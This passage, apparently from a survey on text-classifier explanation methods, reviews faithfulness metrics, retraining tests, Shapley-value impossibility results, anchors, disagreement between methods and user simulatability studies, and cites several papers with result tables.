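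Some evidence also supports the measures. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) compared six measures by diagnosticity, which is how often a measure scores a faithful explanation above a random one. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best and were also the quickest to compute. They are therefore reasonable for screening out useless explanations, but choosing between two good methods is harder than telling a good one from noise. The study did not compare the measures on simple models such as linear regression, where the faithful explanation is known exactly, and left that for future work.

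### Better scores from the same explanations

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly raised faithfulness scores without changing the predictions or explanations for ordinary texts. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. Their method relies on a second classifier, which can learn to recognise reviews with missing words because they look different from real reviews, whether a tenth or nine tenths of the words are gone.

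They trained this second classifier, a BERT model, to sort inputs into complete texts, texts reduced to the highlighted words, and texts with the highlighted words missing. For the incomplete texts it also had to name the label that the explanation was for. A wrapper program then decided how to respond:

1. If the text is complete, it returns the original classifier's output.
2. If only the highlighted words are present, it gives the predicted label a probability of 1.
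3. If the highlighted words are missing, it gives the predicted label a probability of 0.

The explanation was always the top 10% of tokens. These results are for film reviews and use the original form of sufficiency, where lower is better.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness before | After | Sufficiency before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
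| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 92.4 in every case. Sufficiency changed little for the three real methods because it was already close to its best value. With the wrapper, randomly chosen words had much higher comprehensiveness than LIME's words had without it, so a developer could make random highlights look more faithful by these measures than a genuine explanation.

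The trick requires control of the classifier, so it doesn't undermine a comparison of methods on the same classifier if nobody has tampered with it. It matters when a company supplies both the classifier and the explanations and offers the scores as evidence. A customer who tested the system on ordinary reviews would see nothing unusual.

EVAL-X is a set of measures meant to catch explanations that merely encode the label, for example by highlighting a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. It uses a separate evaluator, trained on randomly masked texts, to predict the label from the highlighted words alone. Hsia and colleagues also showed that two simple encoding schemes could achieve optimal scores on these measures.

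Even honest comparisons of area scores between classifiers can mislead, because the highest and lowest possible scores depend on the model. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows this with small artificial models. For the toy sentence, every ranking has a comprehensiveness area between 0.106 and 0.456. A score of 0.4 would be close to the best possible there, but it could be mediocre for a classifier with a higher maximum. The paper's normalised score corrects for these limits, but it takes much more computation and doesn't change which method comes first on a given text.

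### Retraining after removal

When features are removed from an input, accuracy may drop because information is missing or because the altered input is unlike the training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) separate these causes by retraining. Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), removes the supposedly most important features from every training and test example, trains a new network on what is left and measures its accuracy. Accuracy should fall more when the explanations are better.

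Hooker and colleagues tested this on photographs. An image classifier that was 76.68% accurate on complete pictures fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour. A new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from unfamiliar inputs rather than lost information. Under ROAR, plain gradients and integrated gradients were no better than random rankings at finding the important pixels.

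ROAR requires a lot of computation. The study trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets. ROAR also tests a different model from the one that produced the explanations, so a high score is only indirect evidence about the original. And it can give a good explanation a low score when the data contain the same information twice. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a classifier might rely only on "great". If ROAR masks that word, a new classifier can learn to use "liked" and be just as accurate.

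Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, deal with this duplication by repeating the explanation step. Their recursive ROAR masks the top 10% of tokens, retrains, explains the new classifier, masks another 10%, and so on. Once "great" is gone, a faithful method should highlight "liked", and the next round masks it. They summarise the result as a relative area between curves, or RACU. If accuracy is plotted against the share of tokens masked,

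RACU = (area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and the accuracy with everything masked)

A score of 0% means no improvement over random masking, and 100% would mean that the first step destroyed all the useful information. The results depended heavily on the network and the task. bAbI-3 is a set of artificial questions about short stories.

| RACU | SNLI | IMDB | bAbI-3 |
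|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, LSTM | 37% | 30% | 78% |
| Gradient norm, LSTM | 19% | 3% | 73% |
| Gradient norm, RoBERTa | 51% | 25% | 34% |
| Integrated gradients, LSTM | −14% | 33% | 26% |
| Integrated gradients, RoBERTa | 57% | 35% | −28% |

On sentence pairs (SNLI), integrated gradients was worse than random for the LSTM, but for RoBERTa it was the best of the three methods tested. No method was best throughout, not even integrated gradients, which takes about 50 times as much computation as the gradient. Madsen and colleagues conclude that practitioners need to test methods on their own task and model. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to grade faithfulness case by case.

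Retraining can also leak the label. If an explanation marks "bad" as the reason for negative labels, the procedure masks "bad" in the negative reviews but leaves it in the positive ones, in phrases such as "not bad". A retrained classifier can then learn that "bad" signals a positive review. Madsen and colleagues say this can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found that ROAR can overrate explanations. They blurred image classifiers' importance maps, which cannot add any information about the classifier. Depending on the kind of blur, the ROAR score improved in 74 or 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring makes the test remove solid patches instead of scattered pixels, which destroys more of the information in the picture. When half of each picture was removed, networks retrained on one set of bird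 photographs were 71% accurate if the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28% accurate if they formed a rectangle.

Nobody has shown that text has an equivalent of blurring, but ROAR has a more general problem that does apply to text. It measures how much the removed features reveal about the label in the data. A procedure could therefore score very well by ignoring the classifier and removing the words that best predict the label across the dataset. A developer looking for a classifier's peculiar reliance on "Posting" and "Host" needs to know which words that classifier uses, and ROAR does not directly test this.

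### Classifiers trained to accept masked words

The alternative is to train the original classifier on incomplete texts too, so that the tested model and the deployed model are the same. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) extends the idea behind the Counterfactual Training described in the previous section. Training leaves half of each batch complete and masks a random share of each text in the other half, from none to all of it.

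The special training did not reduce accuracy on complete texts across 16 datasets, although it took up to about twice as many passes through the data. The larger of the two networks sometimes failed to train properly on two artificial tasks. Madsen and colleagues also ran a statistical test that compares the network's internal activity on the masked texts with its activity on held-out data. The test often flagged the masked texts as unfamiliar to ordinary classifiers, but rarely to the specially trained ones, except on a few datasets when every word was masked.

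They then masked tokens in steps and recalculated the explanation each time, as in recursive ROAR, but did not retrain the model. The scores are for short film reviews (SST2).

| Method | RACU |
|---|---|
| Gradient × input, with signs | −12% |
| Gradient × input, signs ignored | 24% |
| Gradient norm | 40% |
| Integrated gradients, signs ignored | 45% |
| Occlusion, signs ignored | 55% |
| Integrated gradients, with signs | 106% |
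| Occlusion, with signs | 171% |
| Beam search for the best score | 187% |

Scores can exceed 100% because masking some words can harm a prediction more than masking all of them. A method that assigns signed scores can remove the words that support the label and leave those that oppose it, which pushes the classifier towards the wrong answer. In the toy sentence, deleting every word leaves the probability of "positive" at 0.622, but deleting only "not" lowers it to 0.182. The highest RACU scores therefore partly reflect how well a method can leave behind text that opposes the prediction.

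Madsen and colleagues expected occlusion to do well because the special training lets it mask words without confusing the classifier. That is a fair argument, and occlusion may really be more faithful for these models. But occlusion and the test both mask words, so the result would be more convincing if occlusion also won a test that didn't. The training solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs but not the problem of interacting words.

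This is still the best available remedy for a new classifier, though not for one already in use, because it tests the model that people will use and each test takes little compute.

### How recent papers use these measures

Researchers still use removal measures widely, often without these cautions. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compares methods by comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and says its measures are widely recognised as "reliable and effective". It also says that comprehensiveness naturally increases as more of the top words are removed. But in the toy sentence, comprehensiveness falls from 0.635 to 0.195 when the second word is removed.

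Han and colleagues, who introduced Contrast-CAT in 2025, removed between 10% and 90% of the tokens, starting once with the most important and once with the least important. For each order, they reported the average drop in probability and the average change in its logarithm. Testing both orders is good practice because a method can find the few most important words and still rank the rest badly. Contrast-CAT's scores were 1.30 and 2.25 times those of the best competitor when the most important tokens were removed first, and 1.34 and 1.03 times as good when the least important were removed first. These ratios are hard to interpret without knowing the best score the classifier allows. Contrast-CAT also has an advantage because, as noted earlier, it chooses its explanations with a deletion test.

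In *Behind the [MASK]*, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026) used the measures more cautiously. They studied three BERT models that detect dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. The most accurate model predicts a masked word in the sentence "Patient has diagnosis…", while the other two use an ordinary classification layer. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde scored the tokens with integrated gradients, then masked the top-scoring ones and, in a separate test, restored them to a masked transcript. Positive numbers mean the probability of dementia changed in the direction the explanation implies.

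| Share of tokens | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate model, masking | 0.008 | 0.006 | −0.032 |
| Most accurate model, restoring | −0.019 | −0.035 | −0.092 |
| Ordinary BERT classifier, masking | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Ordinary BERT classifier, restoring | 0.037 | 0.081 | 0.122 |

For the most accurate model, restoring the words that supposedly indicated dementia made the diagnosis less likely. Many of these words, such as "cookies" and "reach", came from the picture, not from any symptom. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde warn against treating the highlights as clinical evidence, and note that masking half of a transcript may produce unfamiliar inputs. The comparison between models is open to the objection from *Normalized AOPC*, and the test set had only 48 transcripts. But the negative values are a problem for this model's explanations regardless of how the other models score.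 Removal tests are most useful in cases like this, where the highlighted words do not even shift the prediction in the expected direction.

Papers may also define "comprehensiveness" differently. On the same film-review benchmark, LIME scored 0.187 in DeYoung and colleagues' study, which averaged over several cut-offs, and 0.38 in Hsia and colleagues' study, which used only the top 10% of tokens. The classifiers also differed, so readers can compare methods within either study but not between the two.

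Shanklin and colleagues argue that no measure is correct for every purpose, because the same explanation can be read as different claims. Highlighted words could mean "the prediction depends on these" or "these are enough for the prediction", and the right test depends on which claim the user needs. Comprehensiveness suits someone who wants to know which single word to edit in "The food is not bad", since it correctly identifies "not". Shanklin and colleagues give the example of the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. Official guidance says that the notice must describe the factors actually scored and may not leave out any principal reason. Comprehensiveness would be a poor way to check for omissions, because it can rise when an explanation leaves out a word that the decision needed.

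## What can be inferred about inputs the explanation did not test?

People who read an explanation of one prediction usually want to know how the classifier handles other texts too. If "bad" has a score of zero, a developer may conclude that the word never affects the classifier's output. If the anchor is {not, bad}, they may expect the next review with both words to be classified as positive too. These conclusions concern texts the method may never have tested, so they can be wrong even when the explanation is correct by the method's own definition.

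### "A zero score means the word does not matter"

In "The food is not bad", integrated gradients and Shapley values both give "bad" a score of zero if the baseline is an empty text, because the word's effects with and without "not" cancel out. But deleting "bad" flips the toy classifier's label to negative. Two other classifiers give the same scores for this sentence:

| Formula for s | s, full sentence | s, empty text | Score of "not" | Score of "bad" | s after deleting "bad" |
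|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 − n − 2b + 4nb (the toy classifier) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 + n | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 + 2n + b − 2nb | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |

Deleting "bad" makes the review negative in the toy classifier, changes nothing under 0.5 + n, and makes the review more positive under 0.5 + 2n + b − 2nb. Someone who knew both scores and the outputs for the full and empty texts couldn't tell which would happen. A word's Shapley value averages the effect of deleting it from the full text with its effects when other words are also missing, and those can cancel out the first effect completely. In a text of 50 different words, deletion from the full text has a weight of only one fiftieth in the average.

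People draw this inference even in medical research. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trials' measure of patient survival.

Averaging over many inputs doesn't solve the problem. Scientists often average the size of a feature's SHAP values over a dataset and discard the features with low averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives an example of a function that clearly depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero at every point in the data. The example uses the common version of SHAP, which fills in missing features with values from randomly chosen rows of the data.

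Something similar happens in the toy classifier if half of all reviews contain "not bad" and the rest contain neither word. This version of SHAP then gives "bad" a score of exactly zero in every review, because it runs the classifier on combinations that never occur in the data, such as "bad" without "not", and the effects cancel.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose fixing this by shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating the scores. In the toy example, this makes all four combinations equally common, and "bad" scores 0.5 in half of the rows and −0.5 in the others. They prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero throughout the shuffled data's range, the feature has no effect there, and that a small average SHAP value limits how much the feature can matter. This works for classifiers that read a table of word counts, but a transformer reads words in order, so there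 are no columns to shuffle.

A non-zero score also does not guarantee that a word matters. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the label, whatever values the others take. One of their examples has three yes-or-no features. The classifier outputs the value of feature 2 if feature 1 is present, and the value of feature 3 if it is absent. For an input with features 1 and 3 but not 2, the output is "no". The only minimal set that guarantees this output consists of features 1 and 2, so feature 3 is irrelevant. But if all combinations of feature values are equally likely, feature 3 has a Shapley value of 0.125.

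Huang and Marques-Silva also found relevant features with a Shapley value of zero. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that this can happen with any number of yes-or-no features.

Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that Shapley values are inadequate for explanation. The value of 0.125 is defensible, because Shapley values also average over cases where feature 1 is absent, and feature 3 would affect the answer in those cases. But a Shapley value of zero still doesn't justify inferring that a feature is irrelevant.

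### "A positive score means that more of this raises the output"

Suppose two programs rate how trustworthy a review is using only x, the number of times "great" occurs. One outputs x and the other outputs 4x − 3x². Both give 0 to a review without the word and 1 to a review that contains it once, so with zero as the baseline, every complete attribution method must give that single "great" a score of 1 in both programs. Adding a second "great" raises the first output to 2 but lowers the other to −4.

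Bilodeau and colleagues turned this kind of example into an impossibility theorem. They treat the user as running a statistical test. The user wants to know how the output changes if one feature moves by at most a small amount δ, and must choose between two hypotheses, such as "rising" and "falling". The user sees only the attribution scores and applies a rule, possibly a randomized one, to turn them into a decision.

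Two numbers measure how good the rule is. Specificity is the probability of accepting "rising" when the model rises, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting "rising" when the model falls. Both are worst-case figures, meaning the lowest probability over all models that fit the description. Someone who ignores the scores and rejects "rising" with probability τ has a sensitivity of τ and a specificity of 1 − τ. The theorem states that no rule based on the scores of a complete and linear method can do better:

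specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Completeness again fixes the total of the scores. Linearity here is a condition on the attribution method, not the model. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, the method must give each feature the score it would get if that feature's function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

The proof needs only models that depend on a single feature near the input. For such a model, completeness and linearity require the score to equal the output minus the average output over the baseline. A model can therefore rise or fall near the input and still have any score, as long as its output far from the input brings the average to the required value. The two programs that count "great" are a simple example.

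The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its value and that some of the baseline lies outside the small neighbourhood of interest. It also assumes that the model belongs to a class rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size.

### How often does the inference fail?

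A worst-case theorem does not show how common the bad cases are. Bilodeau and colleagues examine this for a very simple class of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a bell curve. At x = 1, and for a range of baselines, the sign of a complete and linear score differs from the direction of the slope 25% to 50% of the time. For these models, the sign therefore predicts the slope's direction better than a coin flip, but not well enough to rely on.

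They also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and explained 20 test inputs, then moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They checked whether the attributions could predict if raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it did, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all of these tests. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some of the tabular datasets. No method was clearly better than guessing on images.

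These experiments are evidence that the theorem applies to more than contrived models. But they test small changes to one feature, which favours methods that use only the input's immediate surroundings. SHAP and integrated gradients compare the input with a baseline far from it, so the results are less discouraging for a user who wants to know about that larger difference.

### From continuous features to words

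None of the experiments used text, and the theorem as stated doesn't cover words that are either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the same proof would work for discrete features with more than a few possible values, which could include word counts. It fails with only two values because there is no other value at which the classifier's output could change to compensate. If a classifier depends on a single word and the baseline is the word's absence, completeness makes the word's score equal to the effect of deleting it.

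The problem returns when a classifier responds to combinations of words. The three formulas in the table give the same scores, but the effect of deleting "bad" ranges from a fall of 2 to a rise of 1, and other formulas could make it any number. So if a classifier can combine words freely, in the worst case Shapley values are no better than guessing for predicting what a deletion will do. Integrated gradients also works with the continuous numbers in each embedding. The original theorem applies more directly to these, but few users want to know what happens if an embedding changes slightly.

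The scores can still be useful for real text classifiers. In the planted-shortcut tests described earlier, integrated gradients with a zero baseline always ranked the single planted token first for the LSTM. A score can be good evidence when the classifier is simple in the relevant way, but the score alone doesn't show whether the classifier is that simple.

The theorem leaves several safer options. Common attribution methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. For small enough changes, the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. Anyone who can run the model repeatedly can also directly test the change they care about.

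Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many queries such testing needs for models whose output can't change faster than the input. By their formula, five random queries can detect whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%, with 92% sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so for ten features that may change together, it takes about 20,000 queries to reach roughly 90% sensitivity.

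Text is often easier to test, because a user can delete a word and rerun the classifier. Running the toy classifier once on "The food is not" shows whether deleting "bad" from "The food is not bad" changes the label. For ten suspect words, a developer can test every combination of deletions in 1,024 runs, about a fifth of the number LIME uses by default. These runs show exactly how deleting those words affects the label, but not how rephrasing the text would.

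### "The anchor will hold in other texts"

An anchor's guarantee covers only texts that contain all of its words and that the perturbation distribution could produce, weighted by how often the distribution produces them.

Suppose the toy classifier also subtracted 5 points for "terrible". The anchor for "The food is not bad" would still be {not, bad} with a precision of 1, because deleting words from that sentence never adds "terrible". But "The service was terrible, though the food was not bad" would score s = −3.5 and be labelled negative. This review would still count towards the anchor's coverage if we define coverage as the share of real reviews that contain the anchor's words.

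In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) studied whether users can learn anything about other inputs from an explanation. They call an explanation informative if, on a random sample of inputs, it rules out some pattern of labels that the prediction alone would allow. They prove that anchors with a precision below 1 are uninformative if the classifier could be a decision tree of any depth. Such a tree can assign any labels to a finite list of inputs and still give the anchor a precision of, say, exactly 95% by adjusting its labels on other inputs.

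SHAP values are uninformative for the same trees, as are gradients if the model could be any differentiable function. All three become informative when the model is simple enough, for instance when the tree's depth or how fast the gradient can change is limited. An anchor with a precision of exactly 1 is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, because it fixes the label wherever the rule applies.

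This standard is demanding because it counts only what the explanation rules out completely. It ignores the fact that a user can expect the original label 95% of the time when a new input comes from the same distribution and satisfies the rule. The proof is also about tables with continuous columns, whereas a sentence has a finite number of shortened versions. A 95% anchor for a sentence therefore does rule out any classifier that changes the label for more than 5% of those versions. But it doesn't guarantee the label of any particular text, which is often what the user wants to know. Günther and colleagues suggest adding information about how stable or simple the model is, and consider the problem less serious for debugging than for safety-critical or legal uses.

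### "Words outside the anchor were not used"

A prediction can have many valid anchors. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive if it contains at least three of ten listed words of praise, and one review contains all ten. Any three of them guarantee the label, so the review has 120 minimal sufficient sets, and each word is missing from 70% of them.

With the default perturbations, which keep each unprotected word with probability 1/2, a single word is enough to form an anchor. If we protect "delicious", the label survives whenever at least two of the other nine words remain, which happens 98% of the time. Under the empty rule, which protects no words, the label survives 94.5% of the time, just short of the usual threshold. The review therefore has ten one-word anchors, and the program returns one of them. A reader who saw only {delicious} would be wrong to conclude that the classifier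 ignored the other nine words. Occlusion is misleading in a different way, because deleting any single word leaves the label unchanged, so all ten words score zero if we measure the label.

Ribeiro and colleagues prefer the anchor with the highest coverage, but this rule can't choose between ten words that are equally likely to survive perturbation. It also doesn't justify treating omitted words as irrelevant. An anchor shows that its words were enough under the stated perturbations, and a word can be left out because it was redundant. In an example from Lopardo and Garreau, either "good" or the combination of "not" and "bad" could produce a positive label, but the anchor {good} omitted the second route.

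Logic offers a more reliable way to find out whether an omitted word could matter. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the label if they vary while the rest stay fixed. For "The food is not bad", {not} and {bad} are both contrastive explanations. Huang and Marques-Silva use the known result that each minimal sufficient set contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, and that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set if and only if it belongs to some contrastive explanation.

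To show that "delicious" contributed to the label, we need only one group of other words that can be deleted without changing the label, but whose deletion together with "delicious" flips it. In the enthusiastic review, deleting seven other words of praise leaves exactly three, including "delicious", and deleting "delicious" as well makes the review negative. Proving that a word didn't contribute is much harder, because it requires ruling out every such group. Huang and Marques-Silva propose a measure of importance that is based on a list of all the minimal sufficient sets and gives irrelevant features a score of zero, but they acknowledge that it will be difficult to compute for complex models.

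### Scoring necessity and sufficiency separately

Balkır and colleagues developed a more practical approach for text, which gives each word one score for necessity and another for sufficiency. To estimate a word's necessity, they replace it, often together with other words, and record how often the label changes. To estimate its sufficiency, they keep the word, replace others and record how often the label stays the same. They generate the replacements with a language model trained only on neutral texts, because otherwise the model might produce hateful text around a word like "Muslims" and make the word look sufficient for a hateful label.

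They tested this on six BERT classifiers, trained on three datasets to detect either hate speech or abuse in general. They calculated the scores on openly hateful sentences and then looked at how the classifiers handled very different ones, such as neutral or positive statements about the same group. These are the results for "Muslims". Each row gives the dataset and the type of label.

| Classifier | Necessity | Sufficiency | SHAP | LIME | Harmless sentences flagged |
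|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.013 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.042 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.89 | −0.002 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.37 | −0.032 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.042 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.087 | 96% |

The Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers have almost the same SHAP score for "Muslims", but one flags 78% of harmless sentences about Muslims and the other 22%. Their sufficiency scores reflect this difference, at 0.82 and 0.41. Across the results for "Muslims" and "women", the share of harmless sentences flagged has a correlation of 0.95 with sufficiency, 0.76 with SHAP and 0.62 with LIME. The pattern is clear, though it is based on only twelve data points.

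Necessity helps predict a different error, flagging insults aimed at objects. The necessity of "women" is 0.54 in the Founta abuse classifier and 0.96 in the Vidgen hate classifier. The Founta classifier relies less on who the target is, and it flags 37% of sentences that insult objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower", while the Vidgen classifier flags none. LIME, however, gives "women" nearly identical scores in the two classifiers, 0.011 and 0.012.

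Sufficiency probably predicts the errors on harmless sentences so well because the two measurements are closely related. Sufficiency is measured by keeping "Muslims" and replacing the surrounding words with neutral text, while the errors are measured on neutral or positive sentences that people wrote about Muslims. This similarity makes the result less surprising but more useful, because an explanation is a better guide to untested texts when the method has already tested similar ones. One weakness of the approach is that the generated replacements varied in quality and got worse as the number of gaps in a sentence increased.

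### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation tools. Nearly all compared several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, and mostly did not expect the attribution scores to match.

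Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement between six attribution methods. Their text classifier was an LSTM that sorts news into four topics, and they compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words held the same position in both rankings. Random rankings would match about 2% of the time. Gradient and gradient times input shared 61% of their top words when order was ignored, compared with 25% expected by chance. Across all the words in a text, LIME's rankings correlated with those of the other methods at 0.4 to 0.6, and Kernel SHAP's at 0.2 to 0.4. The methods agreed less on text than on tables, possibly because a text has more features to rank.

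These figures may mean that some of the methods are wrong. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods may produce "differently false explanations". The figures may instead mean that the methods measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, and traces many conflicts to different choices of, for example, baseline or perturbations. Simulations in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) partly support this, since a feature relevant with one baseline can become irrelevant with another.

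SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both completeness and linearity, and the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues limits the conclusions that users can draw from their scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also cites the theorem, but wrongly takes it as proof that no method can satisfy a few reasonable requirements at once, which would make disagreement unavoidable.

Both readings are right about some cases, and which one applies depends on whether the two methods are meant to calculate the same quantity. Occlusion gives "bad" a score of 2 and Shapley values give it 0, but neither score is an error because the methods calculate different quantities. The SHAP software, however, is supposed to approximate exact Shapley values, so it is an error when the two rank features differently. When Huang and Marques-Silva compared them on classifiers simple enough for an exact calculation, the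 rankings almost never matched.

Rankings can also differ because the classifier has changed. If "great" and "loved" usually occur together, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on "great", and the next an equally accurate model that relies mainly on "loved". *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be complete, stable across such models and faithful to each of them. Averaging the scores over several models makes them more stable, but the averaged scores no longer separate features within a correlated group. Explanations of a classifier may therefore no longer apply after it is retrained.

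Practitioners have no established way to resolve disagreements between explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, 86% of the responses either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or gave no way to decide. One data scientist described two explanations of a refused loan. A past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in the first and against it in the second, and the data scientist would have trusted the prediction only with the first. But the two methods may have compared the applicant with different baselines, in which case both could be correct about the bankruptcy. Running the model again with the bankruptcy removed from the application would show whether it changed this decision.

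## Do these explanations help people predict a classifier?

An explanation may help people predict how a classifier will label other texts even if it guarantees nothing about them. A classifier is simulatable to the extent that a person can predict its output on new inputs. Researchers test an explanation by comparing the predictions people make with and without it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, use two versions of this test. In forward simulation, people study some examples and then predict how the classifier will label new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see how the classifier labels one input and predict how it will label an edited version.

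Simulatability differs from faithfulness because it depends on the reader as well as the explanation. In the toy classifier, the Shapley values of 1 for "not" and 0 for "bad" are correct, but a person who saw them would probably expect "The food is not" to stay positive, when the classifier actually labels it negative. A false explanation can also lead to correct predictions. The toy classifier only checks for two words, but someone who was told that it works out the grammar of each sentence and decides whether the reviewer liked the food would still correctly predict the labels of "The food is bad" and "The food is not bad".

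A fair test also has to account for what people would guess without the explanations. If a classifier labels 90% of film reviews correctly, a good reader can predict about 90% of its labels from the reviews alone.

### The Anchors user study

Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. Two of the tasks used tabular records, with one classifier predicting income and the other re-arrest. The students browsed ten predictions without explanations, then predicted the classifier's output for ten new records. They predicted ten more after seeing one explanation, and another ten after seeing a second. Each student saw LIME's scores for one dataset and anchors for the other.

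The remaining tasks used a program that answers questions about a picture. The explanations covered the words of the question while the picture stayed the same. The students predicted the program's answers to 20 questions before and after seeing an explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues told the students to answer only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Precision here is the share of a student's answers that were correct, and perceived coverage is the share of cases the student chose to answer. Each cell lists the results with no explanation, with LIME and with anchors, in that order.

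| Task | Precision (%) | Perceived coverage (%) | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one explanation | 54.8, 68.3, 100.0 | 79.6, 89.2, 43.1 | 29.8, 28.5, 13.0 |
| Income, two explanations | 54.8, 89.9, 87.4 | 79.6, 78.5, 62.3 | 29.8, 37.8, 10.5 |
| Re-arrest, one explanation | 83.1, 98.1, 97.8 | 63.5, 55.4, 24.6 | 35.7, 24.6, 14.4 |
| Re-arrest, two explanations | 83.1, 72.9, 95.8 | 63.5, 63.1, 45.4 | 35.7, 24.4, 19.2 |
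| First picture | 61.5, 57.5, 93.0 | 39.8, 71.5, 31.9 | 18.7, 8.6, 5.4 |
| Second picture | 68.4, 76.3, 98.9 | 30.8, 54.2, 27.3 | 13.9, 11.1, 3.7 |

Students were usually much more precise with anchors than with LIME, and always faster. They were slightly more precise with LIME in two cases, on the re-arrest task after one explanation (98.1% vs. 97.8%) and on the income task after two (89.9% vs. 87.4%). Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors.

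But anchor users also answered fewer questions in every comparison. Multiplying precision by perceived coverage roughly estimates the share of all test cases that people predicted correctly, and by this measure LIME users did better in all six rows. On income after two explanations, LIME users got about 71% of all cases right and anchor users about 54%, while both groups got about 8% wrong. On re-arrest, students with no explanation correctly predicted about 53% of cases, and students with one anchor about 24%. The anchor seems to have taught students more about when not to answer than about what the classifier would do. That is valuable if a wrong prediction has serious consequences, and it is what the method is meant to do.

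The precision figures also come from few answers. With 13 students and ten records each, a perceived coverage of 24.6% means 32 answers.

None of the tasks was text classification. The picture questions come closest because the explanations consist of words, but a question is much shorter than a review. The students also had only five possible answers, and one word can sometimes determine the program's answer. In an example from the same paper, the anchor for "What animal is featured in this picture?" is "What", because the program answers "dog" to nearly any "What" question about that picture.

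Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated users with a program, again only on tabular data. A simulated user who applied every LIME explanation to every new record was right 66% to 81% of the time, compared with 93% or more for anchors on the same data. They then let the simulated user apply LIME only when its weighted sum gave a sufficiently confident prediction, and tuned the cut-off on the test data until LIME's precision matched that of anchors. Anchors then covered more records in four of the nine combinations of dataset and classifier, and LIME in five. Real users could not tune a cut-off this way. The 2016 workshop paper found a clearer advantage for anchors, but its simulated user applied LIME to all records within a certain distance of the original. The 2018 paper reports that distance is a worse criterion than confidence, so the earlier comparison probably understated how well LIME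 performs.

### A stricter test, with text

Hase and Bansal changed this design in two ways. They required an answer to every question, so that a method could not gain by covering only a few easy cases. They also chose test inputs so that the classifier was wrong on half of them and guessing the true label would score only 50%.

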